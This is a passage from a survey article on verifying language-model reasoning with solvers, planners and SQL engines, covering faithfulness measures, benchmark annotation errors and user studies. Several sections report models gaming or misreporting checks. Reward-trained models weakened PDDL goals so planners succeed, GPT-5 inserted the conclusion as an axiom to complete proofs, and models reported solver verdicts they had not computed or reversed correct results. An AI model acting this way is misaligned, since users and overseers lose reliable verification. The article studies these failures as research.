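With FLARE, the program does not have to run. This flexibility helped on the general-knowledge questions in StrategyQA, where GPT-3.5 answered 65.5% correctly with FLARE and 51.5% with Faithful Chain-of-Thought. But the answer now comes from the model, so it is no longer guaranteed to follow from the program.

Arakelyan and colleagues therefore measure how closely the simulation matches a real run. They give each program to Prolog, which could execute 67% of them on average, and compare Prolog's record of the search with the model's simulated one. They score the match from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-Lsum, which is based on the longest sequences of words that the two records share in the same order. They also look for facts that appear in the simulation but not in the program, which suggest that the model made something up.

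Accuracy rose with agreement across the four models tested, but four models are too few to establish that agreement itself helps. Perfect agreement would not be ideal, because the programs precise enough to run led to a right answer only 47% of the time. The score also measures wording, so a simulation that copies every line correctly except the last value would score close to 1. The model could also still give an answer that does not follow from its simulation.

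*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness in an experiment with real contracts. Five models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, along with claims that might or might not follow from them. The solver Z3 then gave a verdict on each claim. The models were also prompted to run the solver on the same formulas themselves and report a verdict. All five sometimes reported verdicts that contradicted Z3's, without having run anything.

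The models' own verdicts were nevertheless more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time, against 74.5% for Z3 working from Claude's formulas, and the other four models also beat the solver. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to unstated assumptions that the models use but that are missing from the formulas. A lawyer who received a model's verdict together with its formulas would have an explanation that looked logical but had not produced the verdict.

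### Retelling a result in words

Even after a genuine run, many systems pass the result back to the model, which writes the sentence that the user reads. Python had returned two correct eigenvalues to the model that then misidentified them as the golden ratio and its conjugate. If *z* is the final sentence and *c* is any other text the model has in front of it, then

*z* = M(*q*, *a*, *y*, *c*)

The argument from execution explains *y*, while the user gets *z*.

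Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this last step separately. Z3 determined whether any assignment of true and false satisfied each of a set of small logical formulas, and Huang and Deng checked each result independently. Five openly available models then had to report the results. In neutral conditions, four models never reversed a result, and the fifth did so in 4 of 240 cases.

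When the surrounding text contained a misleading remark, the models reversed the solver's result 61% of the time. In more than half of these reversals, the model first repeated the result correctly and then gave the user the opposite answer. Software that checked only the repeated result would have missed these errors. A warning in the prompt lowered the reversal rate to 14%, but remarks written to counter the warning raised it again, to 43% in one version. The models tested had at most 20 billion weights, and leading models may be misled less often.

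Huang and Deng recommend taking the model out of this step. If the solver finds that no assignment works, ordinary code can print a fixed sentence saying so. The first premise then holds again for the text the user reads. This works only when the solver's result settles the whole answer, as it does for a yes-or-no question about a formula. A user who asks what the result means for a contract or a budget needs an explanation that no fixed rule can supply, and must compare it with the solver's output to be sure the two agree.

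## Translating problems into logic and planning languages

A Python program sets out the steps for solving a problem, so a model that writes one has to know how to solve it. Logic solvers and planners find the steps themselves, so the model only has to state the facts and the question, which it can do without knowing the answer. The model therefore does less of the reasoning, but the result depends almost entirely on whether its statement means the same as the original text.

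### One sentence in first-order logic

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. For example, the *predicate* Popular(*x*) means that *x* is popular. The symbol ∀*x* means "for every *x*" and ∃*x* means "for at least one *x*". The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if".

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, print GPT-4's translation of a puzzle about a viewer named Karen. She binge-watches any Netflix show that is popular. She downloads a Netflix show if she binge-watches it, and otherwise she does not. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show, and she does not download it. Is it popular? With N for "is a Netflix show", P for "is popular", B for "Karen binge-watches it", D for "Karen downloads it" and *m* for "Black Mirror", the formulas that matter are:

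∀*x* (N(*x*) ∧ P(*x*) → B(*x*))

∀*x* (N(*x*) ∧ B(*x*) ↔ D(*x*))

N(*m*) ∧ ¬D(*m*)

A solver tries to prove both P(*m*) and ¬P(*m*). It returns "true" if it proves P(*m*), "false" if it proves ¬P(*m*), and "uncertain" if neither follows. Here Karen does not download "Black Mirror", so she does not binge-watch it. She would binge-watch it if it were popular, so it is not popular, and the answer is "false".

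Kim sorts translation errors into mistranslations, omissions, fabrications (statements with no basis in the text) and contradictions. The table shows how some of these errors would affect the translation of the sentence about popular shows, with the other formulas unchanged.

| Error | Formula | Meaning | Is "Black Mirror" popular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∀*x* (N(*x*) ∧ P(*x*) → B(*x*)) | Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show | False |
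| Reversed direction | ∀*x* (N(*x*) ∧ B(*x*) → P(*x*)) | Every Netflix show she binge-watches is popular | Uncertain |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃*x* (N(*x*) ∧ P(*x*) ∧ B(*x*)) | She binge-watches at least one popular Netflix show | Uncertain |
| Wrong connective | ∀*x* (N(*x*) ∧ P(*x*) ∧ B(*x*)) | Everything is a popular Netflix show that she binge-watches | Both true and false |
| Dropped condition | ∀*x* (P(*x*) → B(*x*)) | She binge-watches everything popular | False |

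All five formulas are well-formed, and every answer in the last column follows from its formulas. The reversed formula allows Karen to ignore many popular shows, so the solver correctly answers a different question from the one intended. The wrong connective makes the premises contradict each other, and a solver can prove anything from a contradiction.

The formula in the last row is wrong but gives the right answer, so a right answer does not show that a translation is correct. GPT-4's own translation has a similar flaw. Its second formula implies that Karen downloads only Netflix shows, but the English sentence does not rule out that she also downloads music. This does not change the answer here, but it could change the answer to another question about Karen.

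### Logic-LM

Logic-LM, a system by Pan and colleagues, gives a language model instructions for a formal language and a few examples, and the model translates the problem into that language. A solver works on the translation, and a fixed rule or a model turns the solver's output back into words. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct."

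They use a different solver for each kind of problem. Prover9 searches for proofs by resolution, as Green's QA3 did in 1969. Pyke applies if-then rules to known facts. Z3 and the python-constraint library search for values that satisfy a set of conditions, such as an order for five books on a shelf. Kim notes that LINC, another system from 2023, also combines a language model with Prover9.

GPT-4 had these results:

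| Problems | Solver | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Right answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (invented facts and rules) | Pyke | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | Pyke | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO (puzzles written by experts) | Prover9 | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | python-constraint | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
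| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | Z3 | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

When a translation did not run, Logic-LM used chain of thought instead, and about two-thirds of its answers on the law school questions came from this fallback. On PrOntoQA every translation ran, yet one answer in six was wrong, and GPT-4 did much better by reasoning in ordinary language. Solvers helped most when the reasoning was long, because describing a problem in logic is about equally hard however many steps its solution takes. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on the simplest problems to 39.4% on those that needed up to five steps.

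Some of GPT-4's errors were grammatical, such as a variable not bound by ∀ or ∃, and the solver rejected those. Other formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning. In one ranking puzzle, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and put Dan and Eve in the wrong order. In another problem, it wrote "eastern wild turkey" as a wild turkey named "eastern", which is acceptable as a formula by itself but did not connect with the later formulas about the same bird.

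### Planning files

The standard language for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A *domain file* lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. A *problem file* gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In LLM+P, a system from 2023, a language model translates a request into PDDL, a planner produces a plan from it, and the model puts the plan into words.

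Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, use problems like this one. Three blocks form two towers, one of them a single block and the other two blocks high, and a robot arm has to turn each tower upside down. A correct problem file is:

```
(define (problem invert-towers)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3)
  (:init (arm-empty)
         (clear b1) (on-table b1)
         (clear b2) (on b2 b3) (on-table b3))
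  (:goal (and (on-table b1)
              (on-table b2) (on b3 b2))))
```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. A planner finds four actions: lift b2 off b3, put b2 on the table, pick up b3, and stack it on b2. Small changes to the file have very different effects:

| Change | Does it parse? | Is there a plan? | Does it mean the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the last bracket | No | – | – |
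| Add `(on b2 b3)` to the goal | Yes | No, since each block would have to be on top of the other | No |
| Delete `(on-table b2)` from the goal | Yes | Yes, but the arm may build one tower of three | No |
| Add `(clear b3)` to the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, since no block is left to go on top of b3 |

A parser catches the mistake in the first row, and a planner catches the mistake in the second. Neither tool can distinguish the third file from the fourth. Comparing their text with a correct file does not work either, because neither would match.

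Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that compares meanings. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met, such as `(clear b3)`, and then turns each file into a graph that links objects to the facts about them. It checks whether the objects in one file can be paired with those in the other, regardless of their names, so that all the facts match. For the three planning domains it covers, Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm accepts two files exactly when they describe the same problem.

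Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, tested GPT-4o on translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language that planning software can read. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8% correctly represented the problem described. A test that checked only whether a planner could find a plan would have passed almost four times as many files as it should have.

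Some of these errors were not misreadings of the request. Models often gave each object a type, such as "ball", although two of the three domain files did not use types. Other published versions of these domains do, so the models had probably learned to add types in training. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The 24.8% therefore understates how well GPT-4o understood the descriptions, although a file that does not fit its domain is still wrong.

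### Results with newer models

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. Their system accepts a problem file only if it parses, fits the domain, has a plan that a separate validator confirms, and satisfies a language model that compares it with the request. A model gets up to three attempts. Each test had about 60 problems. The harder set uses PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numerical quantities, and its problems ask the planner to minimize or maximize something. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt:

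| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: correct | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: matches the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

On the Planetarium problems, nearly all the PDDL files that work are now also correct. GPT-5.5's first attempts were correct 93.2% of the time and Opus 4.7's 96.7%, so repair does not explain the improvement. The sample is much smaller than the one Zuo and colleagues used, and the descriptions are formal and close in structure to the PDDL. Rosa and colleagues note that people's own requests would be less tidy.

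The low figures for PDDL 2.1 are harder to interpret because no algorithm for comparing meanings covers these domains. Rosa and colleagues instead checked whether each file matched a reference file in its objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimize, ignoring object names. Correct files can fail this check. On the Planetarium problems, all of Opus 4.7's files were correct, but only 76.7% passed. The check therefore underestimates the models by an unknown amount. Some of the mismatches are real errors, such as a missing quantity to optimize or incomplete starting values.

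### Training on solver success

A solver's output is very easy to obtain, which makes it a tempting reward for reinforcement learning. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from such a reward. Their models wrote both the domain file and the problem file, so they could change the rules of the task as well as its goal. The researchers then checked the files that a planner could solve against the original tasks.

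| System | A planner solved it | Solved and faithful to the task | Share of solved files that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to write PDDL | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o, repairing its files after solver feedback | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by Zhang and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

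Training on solver success alone produced more files that a planner could solve but fewer that described the right task. In 38.4% of the unfaithful files, the model had weakened the goal, as it would by deleting `(on-table b2)` from the block problem. Others changed the rules for actions or left out constraints. The planner cannot detect these errors because it never receives the original request.

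In Zhang and colleagues' method, one model learns to write files, predict whether the planner will solve them, and repair those that fail. The share of unfaithful files fell sharply, although the training used no information about faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights among the three tasks makes it harder for the model to exploit the reward. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, and the experiments use older, mostly small models, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for leading models.

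### Adding premises to finish a proof

The same issue can arise without training, when a model has to both translate a problem and prove something about it. Kim calls it *formalization gaming* when an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful one would not. The term describes an outcome and does not imply that the model intends to cheat.

Kim's 303 problems came from the FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval problem sets. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the translation and the proof together, Lean accepted 87–99% of their files. When the models were free to choose an answer, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct.

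Kim then tried to provoke gaming by telling the models which answer to prove. Each model had to try to prove every conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. Both attempts can succeed only if the two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, both succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, depending on the model and prompt, but most of these had contradictory premises to begin with. Without the faulty problems, at most four remained. In a further test, Kim added to the prompt that a literal translation might not be enough. The share of wrong answers with unfaithful translations rose from 16.0% (12 cases) under the other prompts to 34.7% (17 cases), although these numbers are small.

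Claude Opus 4.5 judged the translations behind 95 of the 124 wrong answers to be faithful. A faithful translation with a valid proof should not lead to a wrong answer, so in those cases the answer key must be wrong, the wording ambiguous, or the judge mistaken. Each of these happened in at least some cases. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not notice.

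More gaming appeared when the models had to write the proof in a separate step and were not allowed to change the premises or the conclusion. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases Kim analysed, it added the conclusion itself, which left nothing to prove. In 17 it added common knowledge, in 13 it added claims with no basis, and in 12 the additions created a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof. DeepSeek-R1 added almost none, and its errors came in the translation instead.

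In one problem that shows both patterns, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof also needs the premise that the last summer Olympics were held in Tokyo.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the premise | The US won the most medals in Tokyo | The US won the most medals in the last Olympics |
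| Proof | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | Repeats the premise, which is now the same as the conclusion |
| Reported answer | Uncertain | True |
| Did the checks find the error? | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-R1 got credit because the answer key has "true", but its proof assumed what it was supposed to show. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading of the premise "would make the theorem trivial." GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully and completed a proof, but reported that the answer was uncertain.

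### Premises that everyone takes for granted

A simple ban on extra premises would not solve the problem. The medal question needs one, and any reader who knows where the Games took place supplies it without thinking. Wang and colleagues found how common such gaps are when they prepared their confidentiality agreements for Z3. They used a strict definition. A clause *C* entails a claim *H* if no possible situation makes *C* true and *H* false, or in symbols if

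*C* ∧ ¬*H*

is unsatisfiable. If *C* ∧ *H* is unsatisfiable, the clause contradicts the claim. Everything else is neutral.

They relabelled several hundred examples from an existing dataset by this standard, and 109 labels changed. Of these, 89 became neutral where the original dataset had treated the claim as settled by the contract. For example, one clause allows a company to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The original dataset treated this as ruling out use for purposes not stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause does not specify that it does. Two trained annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim needed an extra assumption.

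Wang and colleagues told the models to write any such assumptions as formulas, but the models still left out some needed ones and invented others. One clause required only that a party return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and continuing obligations. Missing assumptions make the solver return "neutral" too often, and invented ones can make it return a definite answer that the contract does not support.

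### What each check can detect

The simplest remedy is to send the solver's error message back to the model. Logic-LM did this, and the share of GPT-4's FOLIO translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%. Among those that ran, the share of right answers went from 80.4% to 79.9%. On the law school questions, the share that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, and the share of right answers among them fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. The repairs let the solver run more translations, of about the same quality. A solver reports an error only when it cannot run a formula, so it would not flag the reversed sentence about Karen.

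A language model can act as a critic that compares the translation directly with the request, and Rosa and colleagues included one in their system. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with 11, in which the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Wrong rejections prompt the model to change correct files. On one set of problems, repair lowered the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%, while the share that the system accepted barely changed. A stronger critic might do better, but the system would still rely on one learned component to judge another.

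*Planetarium* compares a translation with a correct one, which can detect any difference in meaning. Someone must already have written the correct translation, so this method is useful for testing models but not for answering new requests.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, try to do without a correct translation. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. With *q* for the rule and *a* for its first translation, the steps are:

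*a* = M(*q*)

*q*′ = M(*a*)

*a*′ = M(*q*′)

Z3 then looks for a situation in which one of the formulas *a* and *a*′ is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a model decides which step went wrong and repairs it, and the system redoes the later steps.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas initially agreed for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law, and for 79–86% after up to three repairs. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. It identified the first translation as the fault in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic law and 97% for wildlife law, mostly because it was prompted to examine that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement reached 91% for traffic law and 95% for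 wildlife law.

Agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the original rule appears only in the first step. Suppose a model reverses the sentence about Karen. The back-translation reads "Every Netflix show that Karen binge-watches is popular", which accurately describes the wrong formula. Translating it again gives the same wrong formula, and Z3 correctly finds the two equivalent. If the second and third steps were perfect, every rule would pass, even if the first step had made mistakes. The check mainly detects rules that the model translates inconsistently. It is still useful, because a rule that is hard to translate the first time is likely to be hard the second time too.

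The experiments fit this explanation. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. It flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had not. These are rough estimates because the small model also makes mistakes, especially with legal wording. Rules with exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depend on another quantity were among the hardest to repair. Some failed because the fixed vocabulary of predicates did not cover something in the law.

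None of these checks can determine whether an unstated premise is acceptable, because that depends on what the parties to a contract meant or what a court would assume. Wang and colleagues propose leaving that decision to a lawyer. When the solver returns "neutral", it could compute the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict. For the clause on confidential information, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The researchers have not yet tested this idea, and it would work only if the model had translated the clause correctly.

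## Translating questions into database queries

*Text-to-SQL* means translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A database's *schema* lists its tables, their columns and the links between them. The model reads the question and the schema, then writes a query that the database engine runs to produce a table of results.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, give an example from an online forum, where someone wants the display name of the user who owns the most popular post. Slightly shortened, the query has four parts:

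| Part of the query | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| `FROM posts JOIN users ON posts.OwnerUserId = users.Id` | Attaches to each post the record of its owner |
| `ORDER BY posts.ViewCount DESC` | Puts the most-viewed post first |
| `LIMIT 1` | Keeps only the first row |
| `SELECT users.DisplayName` | Returns the owner's display name |

The result is a single-cell table containing "sharpie". In this query, "popular" means "most viewed". If the forum also records votes, a query that sorts by votes would run too and might return a different name. The engine reports an error when a query breaks SQL's grammar or names a column that does not exist, but it cannot check whether the query matches the question, because it receives only the query.

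Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, asked people to find how many authors in a book database are named Adam. The expected answer was 21. Four of the ten people using a text-to-SQL tool submitted a query that searched for the letters "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also counted authors such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39. A user who did not know the answer would have no reason to doubt that number. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such failures "deceptive" because the results often look plausible enough to act on.

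### Scoring a query by its result

Text-to-SQL benchmarks pair each question with a reference query that a person has written. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference. With *g* for the reference query and *D* for the benchmark's database, the model gets a point if

E(*a*, *D*) = E(*g*, *D*)

Comparing results is fairer than comparing text, because differently worded queries can do the same thing. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by accident. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found an example in a benchmark question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The benchmark's reference query sorts lap times stored as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00" because text is compared character by character. The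 query still finds the right driver as long as every lap takes less than ten minutes, so Jin and Zhu had to add an eleven-minute lap to the database to expose the mistake.

Missing data can also hide a difference between two queries. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a shop with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no amount. SQL skips missing values when it adds, so the total for all orders and the total for completed orders are both $100. If the pending order turns out to be worth $50, the totals become $150 and $100. Liang and colleagues looked for such coincidental matches in a collection of ambiguous questions, each with a reference query for each of two readings. In 424 of 1,206 pairs, the queries returned the same result until the researchers swapped two values in one column.

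Some newer tools test queries on more than one database. *SpotIt* (2025) searches for a small database on which the model's query and the reference query return different results. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates databases with features such as duplicates and missing values. These tools catch more wrong queries, but they still rely on the reference query being right.

Execution accuracy can also count a correct query as a failure when the reference is wrong or the question has several acceptable answers. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that "a list of customers" could mean their names, their ID numbers or both, but most scoring software accepts only one version.

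### Errors in the reference queries

Two of the main benchmarks are BIRD and Spider 2.0. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 question-query pairs about 95 databases, in fields from hockey to healthcare. Many questions come with a note of background knowledge. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases from real business applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. One version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions and runs on Snowflake, a commercial database service.

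In January 2026, Jin and Zhu published an audit of both. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 first tested each reference by running its own queries, then reported any problems. Two members of the team independently checked every example the agent flagged, and all four members discussed the disagreements. The team then searched for similar mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added errors that an earlier audit had found in BIRD.

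They found errors in 263 of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development questions, or 52.8%. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries, or 62.8%. Some examples had more than one type of error:

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 |
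| The annotator misunderstood the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator lacked knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

One BIRD question asks which of California's state special schools has the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The accompanying note equates those grades with "K-12", and the reference query sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment. But K-12 also includes kindergarten, the year before grade 1. Suppose one school has 400 pupils in grades 1 to 12 and 50 in kindergarten, while another has 420 and none. The reference query would pick the first school, with 450, although the second is the right answer. A model that follows the note would make the same mistake and be marked correct.

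A Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for a daily weather summary for July 2019 within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake's function takes the longitude first, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine, more than 3,000 kilometres away. It runs without an error because the swapped numbers are also valid coordinates. A model that put them in the right order would get a different result from the reference and fail the question.

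Other questions have no single right query. Many races have been called the "French Grand Prix", but the question about the slowest lap does not specify a year. It also does not specify whether to return the driver's name or ID number. Jin and Zhu had to rewrite the question before they could write a correct reference query.

They also checked a random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and tested 16 publicly available systems on both versions. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The previous leader fell to seventh, and three other systems moved nine places up or down. Four systems scored lower on the corrected version, in some cases because they had made the same mistakes as the annotators. The ranking clearly depends on who wrote the references and how carefully, though 100 questions are too few to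 establish which system is best.

Estimates of the error rate vary with the method and what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues, who developed MCI-SQL, corrected 412 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions, or 27%. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 at random and found that 34% of the reference queries were wrong. Of those 68 errors, 47 remained in the revised set that BIRD's developers had released in November 2025.

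BIRD's annotators knew SQL, worked in a double-blind process and had experts review their queries. Even with these safeguards, people evidently find it hard to translate questions accurately too, and any errors in a benchmark's reference queries limit how well it can measure a model's accuracy.

### Current scores

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on BIRD's leaderboard rose from just under 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. In June, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gave scores of 80.04% for Google's system and about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues calculate that differences of up to about five points on the development questions are unreliable because of errors in the references. If the same holds for the hidden test questions used for the leaderboard, Google's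 lead over GPT-5.5 was probably real, but the later rise from 80% to 82% may not be.

The best system on Spider 2.0-Snow had scored 90.31% by May 2026, compared with 12.98% for a simple agent using GPT-4o. XLANG Lab revised the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu examined them, so the 62.8% error rate they found may no longer apply. But the lab has also published the expected results for all the questions, so developers can adjust their systems to match them, including any mistakes.

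Zhu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training and testing on corrected data. They had audited about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. Reinforcement learning on such data rewards a model for reproducing the errors. Their model, ReViSQL-K2.6, writes 16 queries for each question and uses one that gives the most common result. On a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, it scored above BIRD's figure for human performance, 92.96%, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s.

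The comparison with people is rough, because data engineers and students scored the 92.96% on BIRD's original questions. If a third of the reference queries for those questions were wrong, their answers must often have matched wrong references, either because they made the same mistakes or because the mistakes did not affect the results.

### Whether people notice a wrong query

Someone who asks a new question has no reference answer to compare the result with, so they have to judge the query or the table directly. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten wrote their queries by hand, and ten used a commercial tool, built on GPT-4o, that displayed an editable query beside the question. People with the tool took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, against 64% for those working by hand. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be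 due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and it narrows to 14 points when one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded.

Of the 65 wrong answers that people submitted with the tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. The same was true of 26 of the 43 wrong answers in the other group, so people also make these errors when they write queries themselves. In recordings of participants thinking aloud, positive remarks about a result did not reliably predict whether it was right.

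Explanations might help people spot these errors. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, had 26 people, nine of them new to SQL, repair wrong queries written by models. Each person worked with four kinds of support:

| Support | Queries repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation in English | 56% |
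| Diagram of the query | 60% |
| Dialogue with a chatbot | 53% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Participants liked the step-by-step explanations best and mostly found them useful for locating errors, but half said they did not help with repairs. One participant realized that something was wrong when a step returned an empty result, but a wrong query that returns a full table would not give that clue. Because every query was wrong, the study also could not measure how often people would suspect an error on their own.

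Tools that let people edit the explanation have done better. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) describes STEPS, which rewrites only the part of the query whose explanation the user has changed. STEPS improved accuracy in a user study, though people sometimes overlooked that two tables had columns with the same name. Ipeirotis and Zheng also cite a 30-person study of SQLucid, a later tool that combines editable explanations with visual highlights. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% for an earlier step-by-step tool and 56% for a chatbot.

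Even an accurate explanation describes only the query. For the question about California schools, an accurate explanation would be that the query sorts schools by K-12 enrolment. A reader who knows that K-12 includes kindergarten would notice the error, but one who shares the annotator's misunderstanding would think the query was correct.

### Declining to answer and asking first

A system can also check a query before showing the result. Alrashed and colleagues have a separate model translate the query back into English and compare the translation with the original question. In a second check, a model invents a small database, answers the question from it, and compares that answer with what the query returns on the same database. These methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading text-to-SQL system, which could then decline to answer instead of returning a wrong table.

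Checking a query cannot settle what an ambiguous question means. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) tests systems on deliberately vague requests such as "find elderly people", where the user means people over 80. A model cannot work out that number from the request, so it has to ask. *AmbiSQL* (2025) presents a system that finds such ambiguities and asks the user multiple-choice questions about them before writing the query.

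Too many questions would make such a system tedious, and many of them would not affect the answer. Liang and colleagues' system, AskWise, runs the possible queries first and asks only about choices that change the result. For the shop with the pending order, it might consider two readings of the question and two possible values for the missing amount:

| Reading of "total revenue" | Pending order is worth $0 | Pending order is worth $50 |
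|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

If the user wants only completed orders, the answer is $100 whatever the pending order's amount is, so nobody has to look that amount up. If the pending order's amount is $0, the answer is $100 whether or not that order is included, so the user does not have to say which reading they meant.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 simulated sales tasks with four possible questions each. AskWise asked fewer than one question per task on average and always gave the right answer. Asking all four questions was just as accurate, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. The simulated users always answered truthfully, and the researchers supplied the possible readings themselves.

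In ordinary use, a model would have to generate the possible readings of a question, and AskWise can guarantee the right answer only if the intended reading is among them. If every query the model proposes for the California question treats grades 1 through 12 as K-12, they will all return the same school, and the system will answer without asking the user to clarify.

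## Forcing output to obey a grammar

A database engine rejects a query that breaks SQL's grammar, but only after the model has written it. Engineers can prevent such mistakes by restricting what the model can write at each step. This works for any output whose form they can describe exactly, including queries, formulas, programs and tool calls.

### Masking

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word, a fragment of a word or a single character) in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

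In *constrained decoding*, a parser follows the text as it grows and works out which tokens could come next in a valid output. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has to report how much money Olivia has left after buying her bagels, in the form `{"amount": 8}`, with a whole number after the colon. When it reaches the number, its probabilities might be:

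| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `8` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| `20` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.375 |
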